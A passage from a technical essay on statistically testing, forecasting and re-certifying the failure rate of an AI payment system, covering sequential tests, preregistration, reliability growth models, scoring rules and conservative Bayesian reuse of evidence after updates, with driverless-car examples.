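| Wald, a look after every failure | about 14,500 | none |

O'Brien and Fleming's design seems the best choice for most companies, because it saves about a fifth of the payments on average and adds only 3% to the longest possible test. The interim looks at the data should be timed by the number of failures rather than by date, since the failures carry most of the information. Newer methods, called alpha-spending functions, let the spacing between looks vary.

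A confidence sequence gives the company even more freedom, because it can look whenever it likes and stop for any reason, such as running out of money. The sequence is a series of intervals, one for each look, calculated so that in at least 95% of studies every interval contains the true value. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. After 20 failures for A and 8 for B, a simple version, which averages scores like Wald's over every possible value of B's share of the failures, puts the ratio of B's failure rate to A's between 0.10 and 1.3, compared with 0.15 to 0.95 for the ordinary interval. If the observed ratio stayed at 0.4, the sequence would exclude equal rates only after about 52 failures in total, or 18,600 payments per design. The ordinary interval barely excluded equal rates at 10,000 payments per design.

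Waymo instead publishes its human benchmarks, methods and planned analyses first, then runs each comparison when an earlier power analysis indicates that it could detect a difference. For fatal crashes, it has so far published only the benchmark. This rule is sound as long as the timing of the comparison depends on miles driven and not on the number of deaths. Waymo can see its own crash records throughout, so readers have to trust that the results did not influence the timing.

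Waymo regularly updates its public comparisons using ordinary 95% intervals, and each update is another look at accumulating data. The repeated looks hardly matter for an 82% reduction in injury crashes. But a comparison of deaths would need one of the corrections above, because its first significant result may be only just significant.

### Registering a rule for changing the system

All of these plans assume that B stays the same, which the company can ensure by freezing its memory. But the company doesn't intend to freeze the memory in service. After several months, a frozen memory will lack the new account numbers that suppliers have sent, so B may do worse in the test than it would in service. It may also do better, because a frozen memory can't store anything from a forged invoice.

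The alternative is to let B learn during the test and register the rule by which it may change. The plan would then have to fix:

- what can cause a change, such as a weekly update or a new model from the supplier
- which data go into it, such as cases that auditors have already reviewed
- which check it must pass before it handles live payments
- when staff must undo it
- how many other changes the engineers may make, and how they will report them

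Vaccaro's template allows for this kind of rule in experiments with several stages. One of her examples adds 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy falls below 20% and switches to harder questions if it exceeds 90%. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes personalised content, limited the number of changes the researchers could make, kept every failed attempt, and ruled out tuning a later version on the test data and then presenting the same data as fresh evidence.

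The check before each change is likely to be weak. At a failure rate of 0.08%, replaying 5,000 old invoices produces about four failures. The check would reveal a tenfold increase but could easily miss a doubling.

A successful test of this kind supports a claim about B together with its update rule, not about any one version of B, and it covers only one learning history.

Wald's score can still be used if B is updated during the test. If B is never better than A, each failure is at least as likely to come from B as from A, so the score doesn't tend to rise. A score of 32 is therefore evidence that B was better during at least part of the test, but not that its latest version is better. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) recommends a wider family of such scores, called e-values, partly because they remain valid without assumptions about how testers choose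 their cases. Linked failures can still inflate the score. If one mistake by A misdirects five payments, counting each payment as a failure multiplies the score by more than four, so the company should count the mistake as one failure.

The plan also needs a rule for unplanned changes. Agarwal and Jain could identify their models only by the provider's names for them, and had to assume that the provider did not change anything during the study. If a supplier replaces a model that both A and B use, random assignment keeps the comparison fair before and after the change, and the plan can allow the company to analyse the two periods separately. If only B's model changes, the company has to start again or limit its claim to the sequence of versions it tested.

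### Whether to require registration

Horton and colleagues, quoted by Vaccaro, doubt that registration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Expensive experiments limit how many analyses a researcher can try, and anyone who doubts a cheap one can run it again. Vaccaro replies that low cost is the reason to register, because it makes it easy to search for a good result. Publishing the code doesn't solve this, because the code lets others repeat the final analysis but doesn't show how many came before it. Her argument seems right for most tests of agents, and stronger for failures in live use, which outsiders can't rerun.

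A company could also abuse registration by running the test first and registering it afterwards, or by privately registering twenty plans and publishing the one that worked. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and OSF makes registrations public after a set period, but neither can detect a test that someone has already run. Vaccaro proposes that researchers declare that they have not begun collecting data. Someone willing to lie could still do so, but they would have to make a false statement rather than just leave something out.

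The evidence that registration improves results comes mostly from psychology, where registered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This is what we would expect if registration works, though researchers who choose to register may be more careful anyway. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that AI conferences and journals should require registration. It also cites a survey in which researchers said registration added stress and lengthened projects, but recommended it overall.

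Engineers also object that much of their testing is meant to find faults, and a tester who notices something odd should follow it up at once instead of keeping to a plan. They add that a team that releases software every week can't wait months for a registered comparison, and that a public plan might show fraudsters what B's checker looks for.

A company could solve the last problem by publishing only a cryptographic hash of its plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. It could then keep the plan secret during the test and show it to an auditor afterwards. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) recorded a hash of its plan and kept a dated list of every later change.

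The other objections are good reasons not to require registration for debugging or for routine decisions inside a company, where the people who run the test are also the ones harmed if they fool themselves. The objections are much weaker when a supplier uses a failure rate to persuade a customer, a regulator or the public, because those people can't see which analyses the supplier discarded. Writing the plan also adds little work to a test that already needs tens of thousands of payments.

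## Forecasting a changing failure rate and scoring the forecast

The registered test will measure how often A and B failed between April and the last invoice, but whether the company should install B depends on how often B will fail after that. Anyone who uses a measured failure rate to support the decision is making a forecast, even if only that the rate will stay the same. The company can therefore score a reliability claim the way meteorologists score a rain forecast, by writing it down, waiting, and comparing it with what happened.

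### Reliability growth models

A constant rate is a reasonable forecast for a frozen release that handles a steady mix of invoices. If engineers correct faults as failures reveal them, the rate should fall, and a reliability growth model extends that fall into the future. One of the simplest is the power law, which appears in NIST's *NHPP power law*, a page of the American standards agency's handbook. (NHPP stands for non-homogeneous Poisson process, a Poisson model whose rate changes over time.) The expected number of failures by time *t* is

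M(t) = a t^b

and the failure rate at that moment is a b t^(b−1), which is *b* times the average rate so far. The system is improving if *b* is below 1 and getting worse if *b* is above 1. On logarithmic scales, the average rate follows a straight line. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, call this pattern Duane's postulate. A bend in the line is a warning that the model doesn't fit.

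A was frozen for its 10,000 payments. Suppose instead that its engineers had corrected a fault after each of the 20 wrong payments, and that the timing of the failures gave a *b* of 0.6. The average rate would still be 0.20%, but the current rate would be 0.6 × 0.20%, or 0.12%. For the next 10,000 payments, the power law forecasts 20 × (2^0.6 − 1), or about 10 wrong payments, half the number expected from the average rate. The current rate would not fall to 0.06% until about payment 57,000.

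The usual estimate of *b* is the number of failures divided by the sum of ln(T/t) over those failures, where *t* is when each one happened and *T* is the end of the record. Early failures make the sum large and the estimate small. Even with twenty failures, an estimate of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about 0.37 to 0.89. With B's eight failures, the interval would run from about 0.26 to 1.08, so the company couldn't be sure that B was improving at all.

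The power law also assumes that engineers keep finding and removing faults with about the same success as before. According to Littlewood, most growth models treat every fix as perfect, or average out the occasional bad one. A model can easily include a probability that a fix has no effect, but allowing for a fix that introduces a new fault is much harder, because there is no limit to the damage the new fault can do and failures from before the fix provide no information about it.

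Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without failing with one that fails ten times in 10,000 hours and has each fault corrected. Neither has a known fault at the end, but they expect the repaired program to fail more often. A power law with *b* = 0.6 would forecast about five failures for the repaired program in the next 10,000 hours. Daniels and Tudor would not trust that forecast because they think such models make unwarranted assumptions about software.

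Retraining makes the assumption about repairs much harder to defend. An engineer can correct a rule about duplicate invoices without changing the rest of a program, but retraining can change a model's answers to all kinds of invoice. It may stop the duplicate payments but bring back an error in reading dates that an earlier retraining had fixed. If the retrained A behaved like a new program with the same *a* and *b*, the company should expect 20 wrong payments in the next 10,000, not 10.

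Pan and colleagues count retraining as a repair, but they would add the model version to the growth model as an explanatory variable, so the failure rate can jump at each release. They describe an experiment in which Faddi and colleagues attacked an image classifier with altered pictures while retraining it. The results show that accuracy can fall before it recovers.

If fixes during testing have produced several different configurations and a growth model fits badly as a result, CSIAC's *Handbook of Software Reliability and Security Testing* (2013) advises against using it to assess the latest configuration or to extrapolate. The National Academies want independent evidence for the assumptions behind any growth model. (What a company can conservatively claim straight after an update is a separate problem.)

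A growth forecast can also be far off during ordinary debugging. In Littlewood's figures for the military command system described earlier, the 40th failure came after 6,380 seconds of running time and the 80th after 20,567. A power law through those two points has a *b* of 0.59 and forecasts 91 more failures by 74,364 seconds, but only 50 occurred. This is a crude fit, and the error was on the safe side, but nobody could have known at the 80th failure that the forecast would be too high rather than too low.

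### Did the driverless cars improve?

Pan and colleagues also fitted a growth model to the 479 disengagements in the California records from 2017 to 2019. In their model, the logarithm of the disengagement rate per mile changes by a constant amount (the slope) each month. A negative slope means improvement.

| Company | Disengagements | Slope | Standard error, allowing for overdispersion | Monthly change in the rate (95% interval) |
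|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | −0.021 | 0.016 | −2% (−5% to +1%) |
| Cruise | 154 | −0.072 | 0.012 | −7% (−9% to −5%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | −0.146 | 0.042 | −14% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 58 | +0.008 | 0.023 | +1% (−4% to +5%) |

Waymo's monthly counts have twice the variance that an ordinary Poisson model assumes. That model gives Waymo's slope of −0.021 a standard error of 0.011, which puts the slope 1.9 standard errors below zero, an improvement on the edge of statistical significance. Allowing for the extra variance multiplies the standard error by about √2, to 0.016, and the slope is then only 1.3 standard errors below zero. Over two years, a slope of −0.021 would mean a 40% fall in the rate, but the interval runs from a 72% fall to a 28% rise. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is more honest to keep monitoring Waymo than to report progress.

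The results for Cruise and Pony AI still hold after the correction, but the correction only widens the margins. It doesn't explain the extra variation, which could come from bad months, changes in the fleet or changes in the routes. If a company moved its tests to easier streets, its rate would fall even if its software stayed the same. The slope also doesn't measure how high the rate is. Waymo, for example, had the lowest rate of the four and no clear trend.

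These figures describe old software, from 2019 and earlier. Even at the time, a fall in disengagements did not necessarily mean a fall in crashes, because whether a car leaves autonomous mode often depends on a person's judgement. A nervous test driver takes over in situations the car would have handled, and an inattentive one lets a dangerous manoeuvre pass unrecorded. A company can therefore lower its count by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. Pan and colleagues warn against pooling disengagements with collisions, which are rarer and more severe, unless the analyst has an explicit model of severity.

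### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score for a binary event is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher scores are better. Both are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

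Some natural-looking scores lack this property. Suppose a forecaster believes that each payment has a 0.2% chance of going wrong, and the company sets the penalty equal to the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome. The expected penalty is about 0.004 for a forecast of 0.2% but only 0.002 for a forecast of zero, so the company rewards forecasters for claiming that failures never happen.

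The Brier score removes that incentive, but stating zero raises the expected penalty by only 4 millionths per payment. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecast of zero much more heavily, because the forecaster gets a score of minus infinity at the first failure.

Both kinds of forecaster, those who expect growth and those who don't, can state a whole distribution for the number of failures. Someone who expects B's rate of 8 in 10,000 to stay constant would forecast 16 wrong payments in the next 20,000, and someone who expects a power law with a *b* of 0.63 would forecast 8. Suppose B then makes 14. If both forecasters use Poisson distributions, their scores differ by

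14 × ln(16/8) − (16 − 8) = 1.70

in favour of the forecast of 16. That forecast gave a probability of 9.3% to exactly 14 failures, and the forecast of 8 gave it 1.7%, so the first was about 5.5 times as high.

This is only modest evidence, since the forecast of 8 would have scored better if B had made 11 or fewer wrong payments. Even if the true expected number were 16, a count that low would occur about one time in eight. Forecasters who think B's failures come in clusters should use a wider distribution than the Poisson, or a single bad month will ruin their score.

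A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 1% of the payments given a 1% chance of failure should fail. When failures are rare, checking calibration takes many payments. If a forecaster gives each of 10,000 payments a 0.1% chance of failure, the expected number of failures is 10, and anything from 4 to 17 is consistent with good calibration. If the true rate were twice as high, there would still be 17 or fewer failures about 30% of the time. Checking the forecast to within 20% would take about 96 failures, or 96,000 payments. For a forecast of 1 in 100,000, it would take 9.6 million payments.

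Calibration also isn't enough to make a forecast useful. A forecaster who gives every payment a 0.08% chance of failure may be perfectly calibrated but can't help the company decide which payments to hold back. Pan and colleagues therefore want a separate measure of discrimination, meaning how well the stated probabilities separate cases that fail from cases that succeed.

### Scoring only on failures not yet seen

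A growth model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any past record. *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions* (Abdel-ghaly, Chan and Littlewood, 1986) therefore compared models by their forecasts instead of their fit to past data. The comparison was needed because different models could give very different predictions of future reliability.

Abdel-Ghaly's doctoral thesis describes the procedure in detail. For the command system, which failed 136 times, he fitted each model to roughly the first 35 failures and forecast the time to the next one. He recorded the probability density the model had given to the actual time, added that failure to the data, refitted the model and repeated these steps to the end of the record. The product of these densities is the prequential likelihood, and its logarithm is the model's total logarithmic score. The statistician A. P.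 Dawid coined "prequential" from "predictive" and "sequential". He proposed judging forecasters only by their forecasts and what then happened.

Abdel-Ghaly (1986), in *Analysis of Predictive Quality of Software Reliability Models*, used this to compare ten models on the command system. The Jelinski-Moranda model assumes that every fault causes failures at the same rate, so every repair brings the same improvement. The Littlewood-Verrall model treats the failure rate after each repair as uncertain. At the 95th failure, the Jelinski-Moranda model's likelihood was 6.5 times as high as the Littlewood-Verrall model's. By the 115th, the Littlewood-Verrall model's likelihood was more than 500 times as high, and by the 135th more than 800 times, so choosing the leading model at the 95th failure would have meant using the worse forecaster for the rest of the record.

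He also checked calibration by calculating each model's probability of the next failure occurring as early as it did. For a calibrated model, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Jelinski-Moranda probabilities tended to be too low, because the model overestimated the time to the next failure, and the Littlewood-Verrall probabilities tended to be too high.

D. R. Miller devised a third method to show that a method can be well calibrated but useless. It passed the calibration check easily, with the best result of the three. It used the average of the last two gaps between failures as the expected length of the next one, so its forecasts were right on average but changed wildly from one to the next. By the 135th failure, the Littlewood-Verrall model's likelihood was 390 billion times that of Miller's method.

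The power law came seventh of the ten models on this record. Abdel-Ghaly found "no universal 'best buy'" across 18 series of failure times and 11 series of failure counts. The Jelinski-Moranda family did badly on most of them, probably because real faults differ greatly in how often they cause failures. He advised running several models on the system in question and using whichever has forecast best so far. Littlewood (1989) adds in *Forecasting Software Reliability* that recalibration can sometimes improve a model. If its past forecasts have all been too optimistic in the same way, the analyst can correct the next one.

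The payment company could do the same with B. It could fit several models to the payments up to the end of March, score their forecasts for April, and then add April's payments to the data. It should keep scoring the model it chooses, because that model may have scored best by chance. Abdel-Ghaly also warns that a model that forecasts the next failure well may forecast other things poorly, such as when the program will reach a target failure rate. For a decision about a whole year, the company should score year-long forecasts, although that gives it only one result a year.

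### Comparing forecasters over time

Short records can be very misleading, as an example from baseball shows. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, list the probabilities that several forecasters gave to a Washington win in each of the seven games of the 2019 World Series. Washington won four. Their figures give these average Brier scores:

| Forecaster | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
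|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight, a statistics website | 0.302 |
| Las Vegas betting odds | 0.295 |
| An imaginary Washington fan | 0.274 |
| The teams' records over ten years | 0.256 |
| 50% for every game | 0.250 |

The two professional forecasters came last, behind an invented fan who gave Washington at least a 60% chance in every game. Seven games are too few to show that the fan knows more about baseball.

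The Diebold-Mariano test is the standard way to allow for luck when comparing two forecasters' scores. The analyst takes the difference between the scores on each occasion, averages the differences, and divides by the standard error of that average, which should account for any correlation between neighbouring occasions. Suppose the constant-rate forecast for B beats the growth forecast by an average of 0.4 a month over 24 months, and the monthly differences are uncorrelated with a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard error is 1.2/√24, or 0.245, so the average difference is 1.6 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the average and standard deviation stayed the same, the company would need about 35 months of scores in total to reach significance.

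The test assumes that the process stays statistically stable over those months and that the analyst chose the number of months in advance. Neither assumption is likely to hold for B, because the growth forecast may be better while engineers are removing obvious faults and worse after a retraining, and the company will want to check the scores every month.

Choe and Ramdas developed a method that avoids both assumptions. It produces a confidence sequence for the average difference in score up to each moment, similar to the earlier one for the ratio of B's failure rate to A's. The forecasters may change their methods along the way. Choe and Ramdas applied the method to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. From roughly the 10,000th game on, the sequence indicated that the betting odds had scored better on average than FiveThirtyEight's forecasts.

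An average can hide a recent change. A forecaster that is ahead by 0.05 a month for 40 months and then behind by 0.1 a month for ten is still ahead on average, even though it has been the worse choice for most of a year. The company should therefore look at the recent scores as well.

Choe and Ramdas's main results also require a score with fixed limits, such as the Brier score. They offer other versions of the method for scores without fixed limits, such as the logarithmic score. The company could avoid the problem by asking for the probability that B makes more than ten wrong payments in a month and scoring the answers with the Brier score.

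### Starting from a base rate

The ten-year records in the baseball example give a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a reference class of similar past cases. The company should score a base-rate forecast alongside the others, because a forecaster who can't beat the base rate adds nothing to it.

For a new release, the reference class might be earlier updates. If 3 of the company's last 12 updates raised the failure rate, the base rate for the next one is 25%, with an interval from about 5% to 57%. But suppose the next update replaces the model, as only four of the 12 did, and two of those four raised the failure rate. A forecaster could equally well argue for 50%. The narrower class is more similar to the coming update but has fewer cases, and no formula determines which class is right. The company can register its choice of class in advance, or score forecasts from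 both.

Software engineers have tried using a broader reference class, programs written with the same good practices. Littlewood found surprisingly little evidence of how reliable such programs are in use. Even good evidence would give only the average for the class, and a new program could be much better or worse. A base rate is a sensible starting point for a forecast about B, but it can't replace testing B.

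### Dated forecasts

Seismologists already test forecasts this way. In California, research groups submitted forecasts for the five years from January 2006. Each group stated how many earthquakes of about magnitude 5 or above it expected in each cell of a map. The organisers fixed the earthquake catalogue and the scoring tests in advance, and nobody could revise a forecast after the period began. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international network, grew out of this experiment and has run similar tests elsewhere.

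The division into cells is worth copying because a forecast of the total can be exactly right by accident. Suppose a forecaster expected 5 wrong payments from known suppliers and 3 from new ones next month, and the actual numbers were 1 and 7. The forecast total of 8 would be correct, but a rival who forecast 2 and 6 would have the same total and a logarithmic score 3.9 higher, if both used Poisson distributions. The company could divide its forecasts by type of supplier and by severity, as long as each cell still contains enough failures to score.

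The company would also need a rule for changes during the forecast period. If a supplier replaces B's model in the second week, forecasters will want to withdraw their forecasts for the month, especially those whose forecasts were bad. The company should score every forecast anyway, or ask each forecaster in advance for two forecasts, one of which applies only if the model changes.

Unlike an earthquake forecast, a forecast of wrong payments can change the outcome. If someone predicts 30 wrong payments next month, the company may delay the release or add staff to check invoices. If only 5 wrong payments follow, the forecaster gets a poor score even though the warning worked. The company can ask for a separate forecast for each action it is considering, and score the one for the action it takes. But it then never learns how good the other forecasts were, unless it sometimes chooses between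 actions at random.

### Causes and unprecedented changes

A forecaster can correctly predict for a year that B will make fewer wrong payments than A without knowing anything about the two designs, because B may be getting the easier invoices. In that case, the forecasts would be just as accurate if checkers and memories made no difference, and a company that bought B for those features would see more wrong payments than it expected when it gave B the harder invoices. Finding out whether the design causes the difference requires assigning invoices at random and using a baseline with the same budget.

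A good record is also little help when something happens that it doesn't cover. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and it will fail the next day. They also mention the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused software from Ariane 4 and was lost because it flew differently.

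The leap-year example is less damaging than it looks, because testers know that leap days exist and can test one. A change without precedent is a more serious problem, such as the first time the company allows B's checker to rewrite its own rules. Past forecasts of B's failures all come from a period when the rules stayed the same. A growth model fitted to that period would extend its smooth curve through the change, with margins as narrow as before. Forecasters can widen their distributions, but they can't use their earlier scores to decide by how much. The company should start a new scoring record on the day of the change, and limit the payments that B can release until the new record contains enough failures to compare with the forecasts.

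## Reusing old evidence after an update

Suppose release B.2 has handled 30,000 payments without sending money to a fraudster. By the rule of three, this is just enough to support the claim that such errors affect fewer than 1 payment in 10,000. The company then replaces B's first model, creating release B.3. The company can count the 30,000 payments as evidence about B.3, ignore them, or give them partial weight.

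### Counting everything

To measure its effect on road safety, Waymo pools data from all its releases and compares the result with human drivers. Most of the miles are recent because the service has grown, but the pooled rate can still hide a bad current release.

Suppose the current release had driven only the last 10 million of the 271.3 million miles, and had injury crashes as often as human drivers do. If the rate over the other miles was 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the overall rate would be about 0.78. The reduction compared with human drivers would be 79% instead of 82%, and few readers would notice anything wrong.

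Waymo tests each candidate release against acceptance criteria before the cars use it, and doesn't use the pooled figure to approve releases. It also maintains a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the cars are safe enough to drive without a person. The crash record is a later check on this approval process. If approved releases have done well on the road, that is a reason to trust Waymo's next approval. But the sample size for this argument is the number of releases, not the number of miles, so fifty million good miles by one release only show that the process worked once.

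Waymo defends pooling by citing studies of automatic braking that combine several manufacturers' systems. Those studies, like Waymo's pooled figure, estimate how much a technology helps overall. Finding out whether automatic braking works on one model of car requires other evidence.

Separate figures for recent releases may now be practical for the more common crashes. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, which is enough to compare injury crashes. Crashes that cause serious injuries are harder to compare because human drivers would have only about two in 10 million miles. A release with none over that distance might therefore be no safer than human drivers.

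### Counting nothing

IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, accepts past operation as evidence that a system is "proven in use". But Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, point out that the standard requires this evidence to come from an identical system under identical conditions of use, so evidence from a slightly different version doesn't qualify.

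Under this rule, B.3 starts with no evidence, and a company that updates B twice a year would never collect the nine months of payments that the claim requires.

Salako and colleagues suggest that the rule is arguably too severe. A small change can make a system much less reliable, but this is rare, so the old record is still relevant to the new version, although it is hard to work out how relevant.

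### Reporting the worst case

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is one way to give old evidence partial weight. It also allows an assessor to use evidence other than test results, such as a formal check of the code. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to the road-testing problem that Kalra and Paddock had posed. Their method has five steps:

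1. State the claim. Here it is that the car has no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers, taken as 1.09 per 100 million miles.
2. State only the beliefs that the assessor can defend. Before road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets its engineering goal, a rate 100 times lower than the human one. The assessor is also certain that the rate is at least one in 10^15 miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail.
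3. Consider every prior that fits those beliefs. A prior is a probability distribution over the possible rates, before anyone sees the road data.
4. Update each prior with the road data and find the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim.
5. Report that confidence.

A theorem identifies the worst prior, so nobody has to check the priors one by one. If there have been no fatal accidents, this prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the goal and 10% just above the human rate. Of all the cars that fail to meet the claim, one just above the human rate is the hardest to detect by road testing.

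The odds that the claim is true therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. After *n* miles without a fatal accident, the odds are

odds = 9 × e^((p − ε)n)

where *p* is the human rate and ε is the goal. They reach 19 to 1 after about 69 million miles. The rule of three requires 275 million.

The reduction in required miles comes entirely from the assessor's initial 90% confidence. An assessor who gave the goal only a 10% chance would need 476 million miles, more than the rule of three requires. Zhao and colleagues suggest that high confidence could come from a simple backup system that stops the car safely and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Even so, few developers could defend 90% confidence that an untested car is 100 times safer than human drivers.

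A single failure can make CBI far more demanding. After one fatal accident, the assessor would need 3.9 billion miles to claim a rate of 0.412 per 100 million miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a standard Bayesian calculation that initially treats all rates as equally likely. The worst prior now puts the 90% belief that the car met its goal at the lowest rate allowed, one in 10^15 miles. A fatal accident would be almost impossible at that rate, so the accident counts heavily against that belief. The result also depends on that lowest rate, which is very hard to estimate. If it were one in 10^12 miles, the requirement would fall to about 2.2 billion.

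*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows that a small remaining doubt can dominate the worst case even before any failure. If engineers are 99% confident that a system's failure probability is below 1 in 100,000, the remaining 1% doubt allows for a system that fails every time, so the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is about 1 in 100. The paper describes engineers who think this confidence lets them safely claim 1 in 1,000, but supporting that claim on these beliefs alone requires a doubt of less than 0.1%.

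These calculations also assume independent failures. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that this assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic. If failures come in long runs, a system with a high failure rate can easily pass a long test without failing. In the most extreme version of their model, the outcome never changes after the first demand, so 30,000 payments without a failure are no more informative than a single successful payment.

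### How doubt about the improvement limits the old record

After an update, the assessor needs a further belief, namely how likely it is that the new release is no worse than the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, begin with the easiest case, in which the assessor knows the old system's probability of failure exactly. Call it p_A, and let *c* be the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, its worst-case expected probability of failure is

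1 − c(1 − p_A)

If *c* is 100%, this equals p_A, so an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse can claim only that it is as good as the old one. If the old system fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and *c* is 99%, the worst case is about 1.1%, eleven times the old rate. The stated beliefs still allow for a new system that fails every time.

A short test removes most of this doubt. After 100 demands without a failure, the worst case in the same example falls from 1.1% to about 0.104%. Longer tests can't bring it below 0.1%, because the assessor has stated no reason to think the new system is better than the old one.

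Littlewood and colleagues warn that applying the assessor's beliefs about an old system unchanged to a new one gives results that are too optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse. Suppose the old system, A, is equally likely to have a failure rate of zero or 1%, and the new system, B, is certainly no worse. If the assessor gives B the same two possibilities, B's expected failure rate after 300 payments without a failure is 0.047%. But B could have a rate of 0.5% in the case where A has 1%. B would then be better than the assessor assumed, yet its expected rate after the same test would be higher, at 0.091%, because 300 payments are much less likely to expose a failure rate of 0.5% than one of 1%.

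In practice, the assessor doesn't know the old rate exactly either. Zhao and colleagues therefore extended their driverless-car example to two versions, with the same 90% confidence that the old version meets the goal. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatal accident, which is just enough to support the claim. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no miles of its own. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the new version needs about 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs about 177 million by their formula, which they give as around 170 million.

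The payment system shows the same pattern. Suppose the claim is that fewer than 1 payment in 10,000 goes to a fraudster, and the assessor was initially 90% confident that B.2 met a goal of 1 in 100,000. The same formula gives the number of payments B.3 must handle without sending one to a fraudster to support the claim with 95% confidence.

| Confidence that B.3 is no worse than B.2 | Payments needed with no old record | Payments needed after 30,000 clean ones by B.2 |
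|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,500 | 0 |
| 95% | 13,400 | 5,600 |
| 75% | 25,800 | 25,700 |

If the assessor is 75% confident that B.3 is no worse than B.2, the old record is almost no help to the company. The 30,000 payments are strong evidence that B.2 was good, but they provide no evidence about the 25% chance that B.3 is worse. The old record would be enough by itself only if the assessor were about 97% confident that B.3 is no worse.

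A longer old record can increase the requirement. If B.2 had handled 60,000 payments without such an error, the requirement at 75% confidence would rise to about 28,800. The worst prior includes a case in which B.2 was almost perfect and B.3 is not, and a very long clean record makes that case more likely relative to the case in which both merely meet the goal. Zhao and colleagues describe such a record as "too good to be true". They advise against simply discarding it and suggest comparing the results with and without it. An assessor who has direct evidence that B.3 meets the goal can state that as a further belief, which makes the worst case less severe.

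### When only the conditions change

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) include a belief of that kind in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. In their example, a driverless car has operated in a city through autumn and winter and is about to operate there, unchanged, in spring and summer. They suppose that 14% of the winter scenarios and 9% of the summer ones are adverse, and on that basis they assign 90% confidence to summer being no worse. They also assume 80% confidence, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 scenario in 10,000.

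The claim is that the car fails on no more than 1 summer scenario in 1,000. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter evidence, the reported worst-case confidence in this claim is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it only to about 0.899. It is estimated that the 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

The rise to 0.899 is hard to reconcile with the estimate that the winter record is worth 120 summer scenarios. The first 200 summer scenarios raised confidence only from 0.80 to 0.844, and each further scenario adds less than the one before, so another 120 could not add 0.055. Calculating directly from the stated beliefs gives lower figures, about 0.83 without the winter evidence and no more than 0.85 with it. The winter record would then be worth at most about 160 summer scenarios. The estimate of 120 therefore looks plausible, but confidence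 probably should not have risen as far as 0.899.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for later work. Old evidence may count for less after a software update than after a change of season, which mostly affects how often the car meets conditions it has met before. A new model in B.3 could fail on invoices that B.2 always handled correctly.

### Where confidence in "no worse" comes from

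An obvious objection is that nobody has measured the assessor's confidence that the new release is no worse. This matters because, in the payment table, the company can install B.3 at once if that confidence is 99% but has to test for more than seven months if it is 75%.

Engineers have long made such decisions without stating their confidence. When Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the evidence supported a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for its main software protection system. A review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, and the regulators accepted that figure. Bishop and colleagues note that it was unclear how confident the assessor was in either figure, or how confident the regulator needed to be. Extensive tests later supported the figure of 1 in 1,000.

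Some changes justify high confidence that the new system fails no more often than the old one. Salako and colleagues describe adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. If the monitor can only take the safe action, the new system fails only on demands where the old one also failed. Adding a checker that can only hold back A's payments is such a change, as long as A's model stays the same and only wrong payments count as failures. Some doubt remains because added safety equipment has, in rare cases, caused failures. The argument doesn't cover all of design B, because adding a memory can change which payments the first model gets wrong.

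For a bug fix, Salako and colleagues would base confidence that the new version is no worse on how often similar fixes have made systems worse. In the earlier example, 3 of the company's last 12 updates raised the failure rate. That supports about 75% confidence, with an interval of about 43% to 95%. Even the top of that interval is below the 97% at which B.2's record would be enough by itself. By the rule of three, supporting 97% confidence from the update history would take about 100 consecutive updates that were each no worse than the last, and the company would need tens of thousands of payments to judge each one.

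The objection is largely right, but the alternatives also make assumptions about the probability that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues show that adding the old record to the new one, mile for mile, is justified if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. Discarding the old record treats it as irrelevant, even if the change was tiny. With CBI, the company can at least publish the requirement for several levels of confidence, as in the table, and let a regulator or customer choose the row. It can also ask the assessor for a probability before every update and score those probabilities as forecasts.

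### Approvals that drift

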